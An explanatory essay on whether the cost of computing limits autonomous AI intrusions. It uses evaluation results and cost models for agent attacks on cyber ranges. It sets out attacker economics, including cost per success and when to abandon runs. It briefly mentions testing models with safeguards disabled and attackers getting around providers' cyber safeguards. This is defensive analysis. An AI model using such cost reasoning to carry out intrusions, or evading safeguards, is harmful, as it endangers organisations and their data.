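# Does the cost of computing protect networks from autonomous AI attacks?

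## What would it mean for computing cost to protect a network?

In a network intrusion, someone takes control of an organisation's computers without permission, usually to steal data, extort money or disrupt the organisation's work. For decades people did this largely by hand, using software for particular steps. Language models can now do much of it alone, and whoever runs one pays for computing at every step. This cost could help protect a network because attackers with limited money may abandon an expensive attack or never begin it.

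### From a foothold to a stolen database

Suppose a furniture wholesaler has sixty employees, an office network and a server that holds a database of customers and their orders. An attacker who wants the database rarely starts by attacking that server. They learn what they can about the company from outside, then get control of one ordinary machine, perhaps because a clerk in accounts opened a convincing email. The clerk's laptop is the foothold, meaning the first machine or account inside the network that the attacker controls. The clerk has no access to the customer database, so the attacker still has to find out which other machines exist, obtain credentials (passwords or their digital equivalents) with wider access, and move from machine to machine until one of them can reach the database server. They then copy the data out.

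Each of these phases is an intrusion stage, and security teams have standard lists of them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses two. The Cyberattack Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (a channel for steering the captured machine) and actions on objectives. In the wholesaler's case, the first six mostly concern the clerk's laptop, and nearly everything that happens beyond it falls under the seventh. Examining the cost of going deeper therefore requires the finer divisions of the second list, MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that has separate headings for obtaining credentials, moving between machines and taking data out.

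Some stages of an attack have always cost more than others. Rodriguez and colleagues say that vulnerability research, the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and sophisticated social engineering used to limit complex attacks to well-funded groups. Finding a previously unknown flaw could take an expert months. They worry that AI removes the labour from exactly these stages, a concern they call the cost collapse argument. They propose tracking the change the way statisticians track inflation, by repeatedly measuring the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve. But an attacker who replaces an expert with a model still has to pay for computing instead of wages, and the computing may be expensive.

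### Agents, tokens and the growing prompt

A language model only produces text, but an agent runs one in a loop with tools, so that it acts, reads the result and acts again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the instructions and the task. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final answer. An agent that attacks a network works the same way with different commands.

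Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and providers charge by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input. Every action therefore costs money, because the model writes a request and then reads the result. In Codex, each call also includes everything that came before it, so the prompt keeps growing. If each action adds 1,000 tokens, the tenth call reads about 10,000 tokens and the hundredth about 100,000. Over n actions, the total is 1,000 × n(n+1)/2, or about 5 million tokens for 100 actions and 20 million for 200.

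Caching and compaction both reduce this cost. With caching, the provider saves its work on the earlier part of the prompt and charges much less to reuse it. Bolin notes that the computation then grows in proportion to the conversation's length instead of its square. With compaction, the agent's software replaces a long history with a shorter stand-in. Even with these techniques, the history still adds to the bill. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 programming problems and examined the costs of one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in detail. For that model, cached input was the cheapest kind of token but still the largest part of the cost in every phase of the work. *TokenCast* (2026) tries to forecast agents' bills while they run, which is difficult because the retained history can be billed again with each future call.

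So later actions in an intrusion could cost more than earlier ones even if they were no harder. Failed attempts also add to the cost. Bai and colleagues gave each model four runs at each problem (a run is one attempt, ending in success, failure or an exhausted budget), and the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. Models also generally used more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved, probably because they can't reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. These were programming tasks, but an attacker's agent could do the same, and the attacker pays for the hopeless runs too. The useful figure for an attack is therefore the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes.

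Computing cost also depends on the amount of work. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, and compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for each with the time it takes a skilled person. It finds that tokens rise as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long would need about five to ten times the tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, but these figures are rough and climb more steeply than the exponent suggests. If the exponent is right, tokens grow no faster than human time, even though an agent's prompt grows as it works. The tokens needed inside a network would then depend on how much work there is to do, and a long attack would need no more tokens per hour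 of human work than a short one.

### What a cyber range tests

To measure what an attack costs without letting agents attack real companies, researchers use a cyber range, a simulated network built to test whether a person or an agent can carry out a whole attack. Simpler tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, check one skill at a time, such as breaking into a single web application. Real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates such an attack in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a company network with about twenty machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

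Testers set a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use in one run. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a run that stops at 10 million may have failed because the agent ran out of tokens, not because it lacked skill. The hypothesis about cost is that an attacker's limited money could stop an attack in the same way.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes early ranges in which the attacker has already gained initial access. At the wholesaler, the test would begin with the clerk's laptop under the attacker's control. Such a range measures the cost of the later stages but not the cost of getting in. It also has no defenders watching the network, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The number of tokens used in such a range is decent evidence of what an attack would cost, though real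 defences would probably raise that cost. It is much weaker evidence of whether someone would have stopped the attack in time.

Ranges have become harder since. AISI's Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through the network. Even so, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that with their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Lack of skill no longer stops the best agents on a network like that one, but lack of money or time still might.

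### The hypothesis

If the later stages of an intrusion needed much more computing than the first, an attacker could get in cheaply but be unable to afford to finish. An attacker who could afford it might still take so long that the defenders notice and cut them off.

Let C be the expected cost, in dollars, of a completed intrusion and W the most that an attacker is able and willing to pay. Computing cost protects the network against that attacker as long as the cost margin, C − W, is positive. In the wholesaler's case, using invented prices, an intrusion might cost $20 for the foothold, $150 for credentials, $900 for moving between machines and $400 for reaching and copying the database, or $1,470 in all. A criminal who expects to make $1,000 from the customer list could easily afford the first two stages but would lose money on the whole intrusion, so the cost protects the network from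 that criminal. It would not protect the network from a rival firm that values the list at $50,000 and can easily pay $1,470.

A foothold can still be harmful when the margin is positive, because the criminal can keep it until prices fall or pass it to someone with more money.

Deep attacks are not necessarily expensive either. When AISI had agents and human testers probe one of its own computing environments, they found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The route chained five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens. This is a single case, but it involved a real system, and very few attackers could not afford that amount.

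### Hours and months

Computing cost could give defenders two kinds of time. Response time is the hours between an attacker gaining a first foothold and reaching their goal, when defenders can still intervene. If an attacker takes over the clerk's laptop at nine in the morning and steals the database at five in the afternoon, the wholesaler has eight hours to notice a strange login and disconnect the machine. Preparation time is the months before ordinary attackers can carry out an attack that is now too expensive or too difficult for them. The wholesaler can use those months to install updates, replace old servers and restrict who can reach the database.

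Cheaper tokens shrink preparation time directly, because the price of a token is a factor in C. If C halves every h months and W stays the same, C falls to W after h × log₂(C/W) months. With a halving every six months (again an invented figure), the wholesaler's margin, a cost of $1,470 against the $1,000 the attacker will pay, lasts a little over three months. An attack that costs eight times what the attacker will pay stays too expensive for eighteen months. Each doubling of the cost adds only six months, so even a very expensive attack does not stay out of reach for long if prices keep falling.

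AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the term "preparation time" for a related delay. This is the time before abilities currently limited to closed models become available, without the same safeguards, in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and ban them, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy. AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An ordinary attacker may have to wait both for open-weight models to become skilled enough and for the price of computing to fall, whichever takes longer.

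Response time depends on how many steps must happen in sequence, how fast the model writes, and how long the commands take to run. Halving the price of a token doesn't make it arrive sooner. Total cost is also a poor measure of elapsed time, because much of the cost can come from the model rereading earlier text, while it generates new output one token at a time.

Lower prices can still shorten an attack indirectly, because the attacker can spend the savings on faster service or on several agents working in parallel. AISI also distinguishes between one long attempt and many parallel ones in its work on test-time compute. Parallel agents help when the work can be divided, such as searching twenty machines for a password, but do little when each step depends on the one before. Sometimes the change that lowers the price, such as a better chip or a smaller model, also increases speed. A more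 capable model, unlike one that is only cheaper, reduces both the cost and the time directly if it takes fewer wrong turns.

Whether computing cost protects a given network therefore depends on what each stage of an attack costs, how fast that cost falls, and how much attackers will pay. Estimating how long defenders have to respond also requires knowing how many hours each stage takes, which can't be worked out from prices alone.

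### Defence by imposed cost

Making an attack require more computation is an old idea in computer security, and slow password hashing is its clearest success. A well-run website stores only a hash of each user's password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and compare the results. In *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme*, Provos and Mazières (1999) presented bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash function. If one hash takes a quarter of a second, a user logging in barely notices, but a thief with one comparable processor needs about eight years to make a billion guesses. Provos and Mazières also showed that any secure password scheme has to require more computation as hardware improves, and bcrypt lets the site's owner increase the amount.

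*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) applies the idea to AI. It argues that security, like cryptocurrency, now depends on raw computation. To secure a system, its owner must spend more tokens finding the flaws than attackers will, and the market value of an exploit determines how much attackers will spend. The essay rightly centres the calculation on the attacker's willingness to pay, but it is about finding flaws in software before an attack and says little about the cost of moving through a network afterwards.

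The wholesaler has no setting like bcrypt's for increasing the computation an attack needs. Model developers, chip makers and competition among providers determine what a token costs, and the attacker chooses which model to use. Defenders can hope to influence how many tokens an attack needs, and Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging defences by the cost they impose on attackers who use AI. But the number of tokens has no guaranteed minimum. Provos and Mazières could expect bcrypt to hold unless there was a major breakthrough in complexity theory, whereas the fewest tokens needed for an intrusion has only been observed with current agents, and AISI expects that it may change as models improve.

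## How is the cost of an autonomous attack measured?

### The bill for one run

Most published figures for the cost of an AI attack start from the provider's bill for using the model. OpenAI bills each type of token at its own rate. Its *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of new input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input. Storing new text in the cache for half an hour costs $10 per million tokens.

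Because these rates differ so much, the mix of token types can affect the cost more than the total number of tokens. The agent in the previous section takes 200 actions that add 1,000 tokens each, so it reads about 20 million tokens in all. If the model writes 300 of each 1,000 tokens and its tools produce the rest, the run would cost about $163 without caching. With caching, it would cost a little over $12: about $8 to reread the history, $2 to store new text and $2.40 for output.

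Rereading still makes long runs disproportionately expensive. A 400-action run by the same agent would cost about $41, more than three times as much as a run half as long. Compaction stops this growth by shortening the history. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, apply it whenever the history passes 130,000 tokens. At Astra's cached rate, that limit would keep the cost of rereading to about five cents per call.

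The discounts also differ between providers and change over time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices as OpenAI charges for Astra, but only $0.20 per million tokens for cached text, a fortieth of the input price. Anthropic previously charged a tenth. Anthropic also doubles the price of Fable 5.2 for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI takes 40% off background requests that can wait eight hours, so an attacker in no hurry can pay well below the standard rate.

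Neither the price per token nor the number of tokens is a reliable guide to what a run costs. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than earlier models despite its higher token prices, and reports that it needed far fewer output tokens in several evaluations. Token budgets usually count every token equally, but an output token from Fable 5.2 costs 200 times as much as a cached one, so two runs of 50 million tokens can have very different bills even on the same model.

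### Costs that the bill omits

Besides the model, an attacker pays for computers to run the attack from, for preparation and for people's time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends counting all such costs when comparing what agents achieve for a given amount of money. However, published figures for cyberattacks usually include only the cost of the model.

Infrastructure may add little to the cost. OpenAI charges between $0.03 and $1.92 per 20 minutes for the containers in which an agent runs its commands, though a criminal would probably pay more for machines that investigators can't trace. Labour could easily cost more than the tokens. Someone who values their time at $40 an hour and spends two hours choosing the wholesaler and setting up the software has spent $80 worth of time before starting a $12 run.

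Preparation adds less to the cost of each attack when the attacker can reuse it. Tools that cost $10,000 add $10,000 to the cost of a single intrusion, but only $10 per intrusion if they are used for a thousand. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, points out in *When Success Rates Mislead* (December 2025) that a sophisticated attacker who has already invested in tools may pay less per attack than the testers did, while an unskilled one who can't reproduce the testers' setup may pay more.

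Estimates based on list prices are also valid only if the provider lets the model carry out the request. Anthropic reroutes many cybersecurity requests from Fable 5.2 to less capable models when its safeguards flag them. An attacker who wants to use Fable 5.2 has to get around those safeguards, and no published token count includes the cost of doing so.

### Expected cost per success

Irregular's main argument is that an attack can be affordable even when the model's success rate is low. If a model succeeds in 1% of its runs, each run costs $1, and a failure leaves the target unchanged, an attacker can keep trying and expect to spend about $100 to succeed once.

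If each run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so the expected cost per success is c/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) already proposed this measure for language models in general and compared it with the cost of hiring a human expert. An attacker can make the same comparison and use a person for any stage where the person is cheaper, so the cost measured for one model is an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest available method.

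Irregular gives two results for a leading model of the time. In a challenge involving a misused encryption scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, or $224 per success. In a harder challenge, the model had to move between machines and exploit a publicly known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success.

A successful run in the harder challenge cost $7.15, so failures account for more than 99% of the $965. Failed runs are expensive because many continue until they reach the testers' limit, here 1,000 steps. If no successful run needed more than $10, an attacker who stopped every run at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success.

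These estimates may also be very imprecise. Irregular doesn't report how many runs it made or how many succeeded, but each success rate is consistent with a single success, one in 59 runs and the other in 24. If the harder challenge had one success in 24 runs, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be between $190 and $38,000.

An attacker who budgets only the average cost of a success may still fail, even if that average is precise. For the encryption challenge, $224 would pay for about 59 runs, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 90% chance would take about 135 runs and cost $515.

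The formula c/p also assumes that the chance of success is the same after a failed run, which is often false. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which a model's repeated runs at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Some tasks are beyond a given model, and others are easy for it. Suppose runs cost $10 and succeed half the time on one company's network but 1% of the time on another's. The expected cost of a successful attack is $20 on the first network and $1,000 on the second, but a tester who pooled equal numbers of runs on both would report $39, which is wrong for both.

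When a model never succeeds, the amount spent still gives a rough minimum for the cost of a success. If all n runs fail, a standard statistical rule puts the success rate probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so the expected cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. Spending $10,000 without success suggests a cost above about $3,300, whereas spending $2 suggests only that it is above about 67 cents. For this reason, Irregular asks testers to report what they spent on unsolved challenges.

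Irregular limits the metric to attackers who can try many times, usually against many targets, and who lose little when they fail. Government hackers attacking one well-defended system may get only a few attempts before someone notices, so the success rate can matter more to them than the cost.

### When to stop a run

The expected cost per success depends on how much the attacker is willing to spend on each run. Suppose an attacker starts 100 runs and stops each one at $2. If two succeed just before the limit, the attacker pays $200, or $100 per success. With a limit of $10, perhaps 30 runs succeed at an average of $6 and the other 70 cost $10 each, so each success costs about $29. Raising the limit to $40 might add only five successes, at $25 each, while the 65 failures would cost $40 each. The success rate would rise from 30% to 35%, and the cost per success would rise from $29 to $83.

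AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, shows the same pattern in real tests on difficult challenges. As the token budget grows, the cost per success first falls because more runs have time to finish. It then rises because the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or can't solve the problem.

An attacker spends the least per success by continuing a run only while the next dollar spent on it gives a better chance of success than a dollar spent on new runs. If new runs cost $29 per success, each dollar spent on them gives about a 3.4% chance, so a run whose next dollar gives only a 1% chance isn't worth continuing.

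Runs under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. In Irregular's tests with a limit of 1,000 steps, average costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few. These costs are plausible given how much of an agent's input is cached. At GPT-6.2 Astra's current prices, a run of 50 million tokens would cost about $49 if 97% were cached input, 2% new input and 1% output. With no caching, it would cost over $400.

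Large token budgets reveal abilities that small ones miss. AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so each additional percentage point took more tokens than the last. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. On average, the model would use at most 40 million tokens per success with the smaller budget and at least 117 million with the larger one, because its failed attempts alone would use that many. An attacker willing to accept any victim might therefore choose the small budget to save tokens, even though a tester who wants to know what the model can do should choose the large one.

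However, many short runs can't always replace a long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most on question-answering tests and least on tasks where the agent's actions have lasting effects on its environment, as they do in an intrusion. The best token limit may also be higher than tests have reached so far, because all ten models the study examined on capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

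### The cost of a chain of stages

An intrusion has several stages, and its total cost depends on what the attacker loses after a failure. Let cᵢ be the average cost of one attempt at stage i and pᵢ the chance that the attempt succeeds.

If progress survives, the attacker repeats only the stage that failed. Stage i then takes 1/pᵢ attempts on average, and the expected cost of the intrusion is

C = c₁/p₁ + c₂/p₂ + … + cₙ/pₙ.

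If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, each attempt includes the first stage, reaches the second with probability p₁, the third with probability p₁p₂, and so on. The expected cost of an attempt is c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …, where cᵢ is the cost of trying stage i, and the attempt succeeds with probability p₁p₂…pₙ. Dividing the expected cost by that probability gives the expected cost of a completed intrusion.

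Suppose the four stages of the attack on the wholesaler cost $2, $8, $20 and $55 per attempt, and each attempt succeeds half the time. If the attacker only has to repeat the stage that failed, each stage takes two attempts on average, and the intrusion costs an average of $170. If any failure sends the attacker back to the first stage, half the runs reach the second stage, a quarter reach the third and an eighth reach the fourth. A run then costs an average of $2 + $4 + $5 + $6.88, or about $17.88, and one run in 16 succeeds, so the intrusion costs an average of $286.

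| Stage | Cost per attempt | Total if progress survives | Total if every failure means starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | $2 | $4 | $32 |
| Obtaining credentials | $8 | $16 | $64 |
| Moving between machines | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| Taking the data | $55 | $110 | $110 |
| Whole intrusion | | $170 | $286 |

The extra $116 all comes from repeating the first three stages. Getting in costs eight times as much because the attacker has to do it 16 times on average instead of twice. The last stage costs the same in both cases because losing the earlier work after a failure doesn't change how many attempts the last stage needs.

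Forcing attackers to start again, as defenders do when they find and remove an intruder, adds much more to the cost for an unreliable agent than for a reliable one. If each stage succeeded nine times in ten, the intrusion would cost $94 if the agent kept its progress after a failure and $100 if it had to start again. If each stage succeeded one time in five, the costs would be $425 and $3,025.

### The half-life model

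The half-life model extends the chain to a very large number of small steps, any of which can end the attempt. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies this model to METR's tests of AI agents on software and reasoning tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a human takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

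Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is T, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T). Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes five-hour tasks half the time completes ten-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

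The expected cost per success is proportional to t × 2^(t/T), where t is the time the task would take a human and T is the half-life, the task length at which half of runs succeed. This assumes that a run's cost is proportional to t, which AISI's comparison of tokens with human time roughly supports, and that failed runs cost as much as successful ones. The table uses a half-life of five hours and an invented price of $10 per run for each hour the task would take a human. Its last two columns use a curve that later work fitted to the same kind of data, in which the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

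| Task length | Success, half-life model | Cost per success | Success, gentler curve | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 50% | $100 | 50% | $100 |
| 10 hours | 25% | $400 | 35% | $286 |
| 20 hours | 6% | $3,200 | 20% | $983 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $102,400 | 9% | $4,471 |

If the half-life model described intrusions, networks would be well protected from long attacks for some time. Halving the price of tokens would only reduce the cost of the 40-hour attack to $51,200. A better AI model that doubled the half-life to ten hours would cut the cost to $6,400.

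Ord thought the pattern was indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, since one would expect a constant failure rate if any failed step ruined the whole task. But he presented the constant rate as a rough fit, and METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already suggested that it was too simple. A constant rate implies that the 80% time horizon is about a third as long as the 50% one, but the study found it to be only a quarter to a sixth as long. Agents failed more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts from their 50% horizon.

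Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. The probability of success is then 2^(−(t/T)^k). With k = 1 this is the half-life model, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls over time. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, generally between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant failure rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) puts the typical k for agents at about 0.6, the value used for the gentler curve in the table.

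The difference is very large for long attacks, but the data don't show exactly how large. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull. In one version of METR's curve, an agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds at 40-hour tasks 11% of the time, for a cost of $3,600 at the prices above. These curves agree near the 50% horizon, where there are many results, but diverge on very long tasks, where there are few.

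### Can agents recover from mistakes?

A falling curve like Hamilton's could arise even if agents don't correct errors as they go. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder than others. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, and the longer tasks that agents complete tend to be the easy ones, so the average failure rate appears to fall even though the rate within each task is constant. Ord noted this possibility in 2025. Zhao proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's are consistent even with a failure rate that rises within each task.

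Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the failure rate falls within a task. For several leading models, the results suggested that it rises. This conclusion depends on the first steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps in a short one, but Zhao's own experiments show that they can be harder. In one, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48 steps. Most of the drop probably came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

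The shape of the success curve is therefore poor evidence of whether agents can recover from errors. Their behavior after an error is better evidence. In METR's original study, the researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to each problem. On a set of real programming tasks, this raised the success rate by 12.7 percentage points, even though the testers gave no hint about which answers were right. Once the models reached a correct answer, they generally kept it. An agent that could never recover from an error would have gained nothing from further attempts within the same run.

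Whether an agent can recover from a mistake also depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 runs, found that success fell geometrically with task length, as in the half-life model. Among its three tasks with a continuous stream of steps, success fell fastest in the one where a single wrong edit invalidated every later step. This was true even for the largest models, because good reasoning afterwards couldn't repair the damage.

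An intrusion contains both kinds of error. If an agent on the clerk's laptop tries a password that doesn't work, it usually loses a few tokens and can try something else, and credentials it has already stolen remain useful. If it crashes the database server or causes someone to disconnect the laptop, it may have to start over. The four-stage attack should therefore cost between $170 and $286 if the stage costs and success rates stay the same. A cyber range without defenders gives a figure near the lower end because nobody is there to remove the agent.

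## Do the later stages of an attack cost more?

The best evidence on this question comes from The Last Ones, the 32-step range in which the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divided the network into four subnets, which keep groups of machines apart. The steps fall into nine milestones and include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. Different models stopped at different depths on The Last Ones, which makes it more useful for comparing stages than harder ranges that agents have since solved, such as Zero Energy.

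### How far agents get

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing it in 3 of 10 runs. AISI reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. AISI had first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) uses that earlier figure. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 averaged around 22 steps, about the same as the April version of Mythos Preview.

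These averages combine full solves with failed runs. The April version of Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over ten runs, 96 of them in its three full solves, so the seven failed runs stopped after about 18 steps on average. If every step had been equally likely to end a run, and three runs in ten had still finished, the failures would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The later steps were therefore probably harder for this model. But seven failures are too few to be sure, and runs that use up their tokens also tend to stop late.

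Weaker models can complete the early steps of an attack with as few tokens as stronger ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and AISI found that it kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 before stalling. Its low token use early on therefore didn't predict how many tokens the later steps would take. AISI can't tell from the curves whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a plan over such a long run.

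AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that operates physical machinery. The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, but the May version did in 3 of 10 runs. AISI says the April version got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. An agent can therefore fail on ordinary IT systems before its skill with industrial equipment is tested.

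### What a doubling of the budget adds

On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises success by a constant amount. If progress on The Last Ones follows the same rule, and each doubling adds two steps (an invented figure), ten more steps would take five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens.

A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85 at list prices. Under the two-step rule, raising the model's average from 16 steps to 26 would take 3.2 billion tokens and cost about $2,700 per run. Raising it to 32, so that every run finished, would cost about $22,000 per run, and many criminals would give up well before spending that much.

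It's doubtful that the rule holds so far beyond the tested budgets. McFadyen and colleagues measured what the last doubling, from 50 million to 100 million tokens, added for five models on The Last Ones. Three were still improving, but by a lenient standard that required a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about a tenth of a step per doubling. Sonnet 4.5 and the May version of Mythos Preview gained less than that. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its skill, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average that was still short of completion.

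Once a model's progress has levelled off, the two-step rule greatly overestimates how much further a larger budget would take an attacker. An attacker could spend ten times as much and make almost no further progress. That would protect the network from anyone limited to that model, but because of the model's limits rather than the price of tokens. Someone with a better model could get past the same steps without a larger budget. Mythos Preview did so within 100 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 got only halfway on average with the same number.

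### The cheapest successful run

Going deeper looks much less expensive if we count only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. AISI's power law relates that minimum to task length with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a 20-hour task would need roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task.

The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, fits this trend fairly well. Dividing its minimum budget of 30 million tokens by 20 and by 8 gives about 1.5 million to 3.7 million tokens for a one-hour task, which agrees with AISI's rule of thumb. At the average price of a token in the Opus 4.6 runs, 30 million tokens cost about $26. (Opus 4.6 never finished the range, so this is the price of the tokens and not of a successful attack.)

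If token use grows within a task as it does from shorter tasks to longer ones, the second half of an attack would cost no more than the first. The last ten hours of a 20-hour task would use half the tokens with an exponent of 1, and 38% with an exponent of 0.7. Steps that take an expert longer would still cost more, but an hour of work near the database would cost no more than an hour on the clerk's laptop.

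The evidence for this is weakest for long attacks. The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. The method also has two opposing biases. A task counts only if an agent solved it, and an agent limited to 50 million tokens can't solve one that would have needed 60 million, so the token estimates for the longest tasks are too low. But agents also solve long tasks less often, and the lowest token count among three successes will usually be higher than the lowest among fifty, which makes the estimates for long tasks too high.

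### How both patterns can hold

The steep curves average over all of a model's runs, including those that stall, while the power law uses only the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Suppose ten runs reach the same difficult step. One gets past it after 2 million more tokens, the next after 4 million, the next after 8 million, and so on, so each doubling of the token budget gets one more run past the step. Getting half the runs past it takes a budget of 32 million tokens per run, but the first run to succeed needed only 2 million.

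Runs that stall permanently also flatten the average, even if every step takes the same number of tokens. Suppose each of 32 steps takes 1.5 million tokens, and a run has a 4% chance of stalling permanently at each step.

| Tokens per run | Steps completed by a run that never gets stuck | Average steps over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 8 | 6.7 |
| 24 million | 16 | 11.5 |
| 48 million | 32 | 17.5 |
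| 96 million | 32 | 17.5 |

In this example, the 27% of runs that finish use 1.5 million tokens for every step, from the first to the last. The average over all runs makes later steps seem to need more and more tokens, because it rises by 11.5 steps over the first 24 million tokens, by 6 over the next 24 million, and not at all over the last 48 million.

Failed runs raise the average number of tokens needed per success above what the cheapest successful run used. If the attacker stopped every run at 48 million tokens, each success would take about 177 million on average. If the attacker could recognise a stuck run after one failed step, the average would be about 101 million. The results for The Last Ones imply at most 333 million tokens per completed attack for the April version of Mythos Preview and at most 167 million for the May version.

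The cost also depends on how reliable the attacker needs the agent to be. AISI estimated the length, measured in human time, of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. At the frontier, the same increase raised it from roughly 2 hours to 14. Tasks became six or seven times as long with 20 times the budget, so the budget grew as human time to a power of about 1.5 to 1.7.

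At that rate, a 20-hour task would need about 100 to 150 times the budget of a one-hour task, instead of 8 to 20 times. These are rough estimates, and even 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite. They suggest that reliability is expensive, which matters most to an attacker who needs to break into a particular company on the first attempt.

### Work, wasted search and rereading

Extra tokens add less and less progress, possibly because the later steps need more work, the agent wastes tokens on approaches that can't succeed, or it keeps using tokens to reread a growing history.

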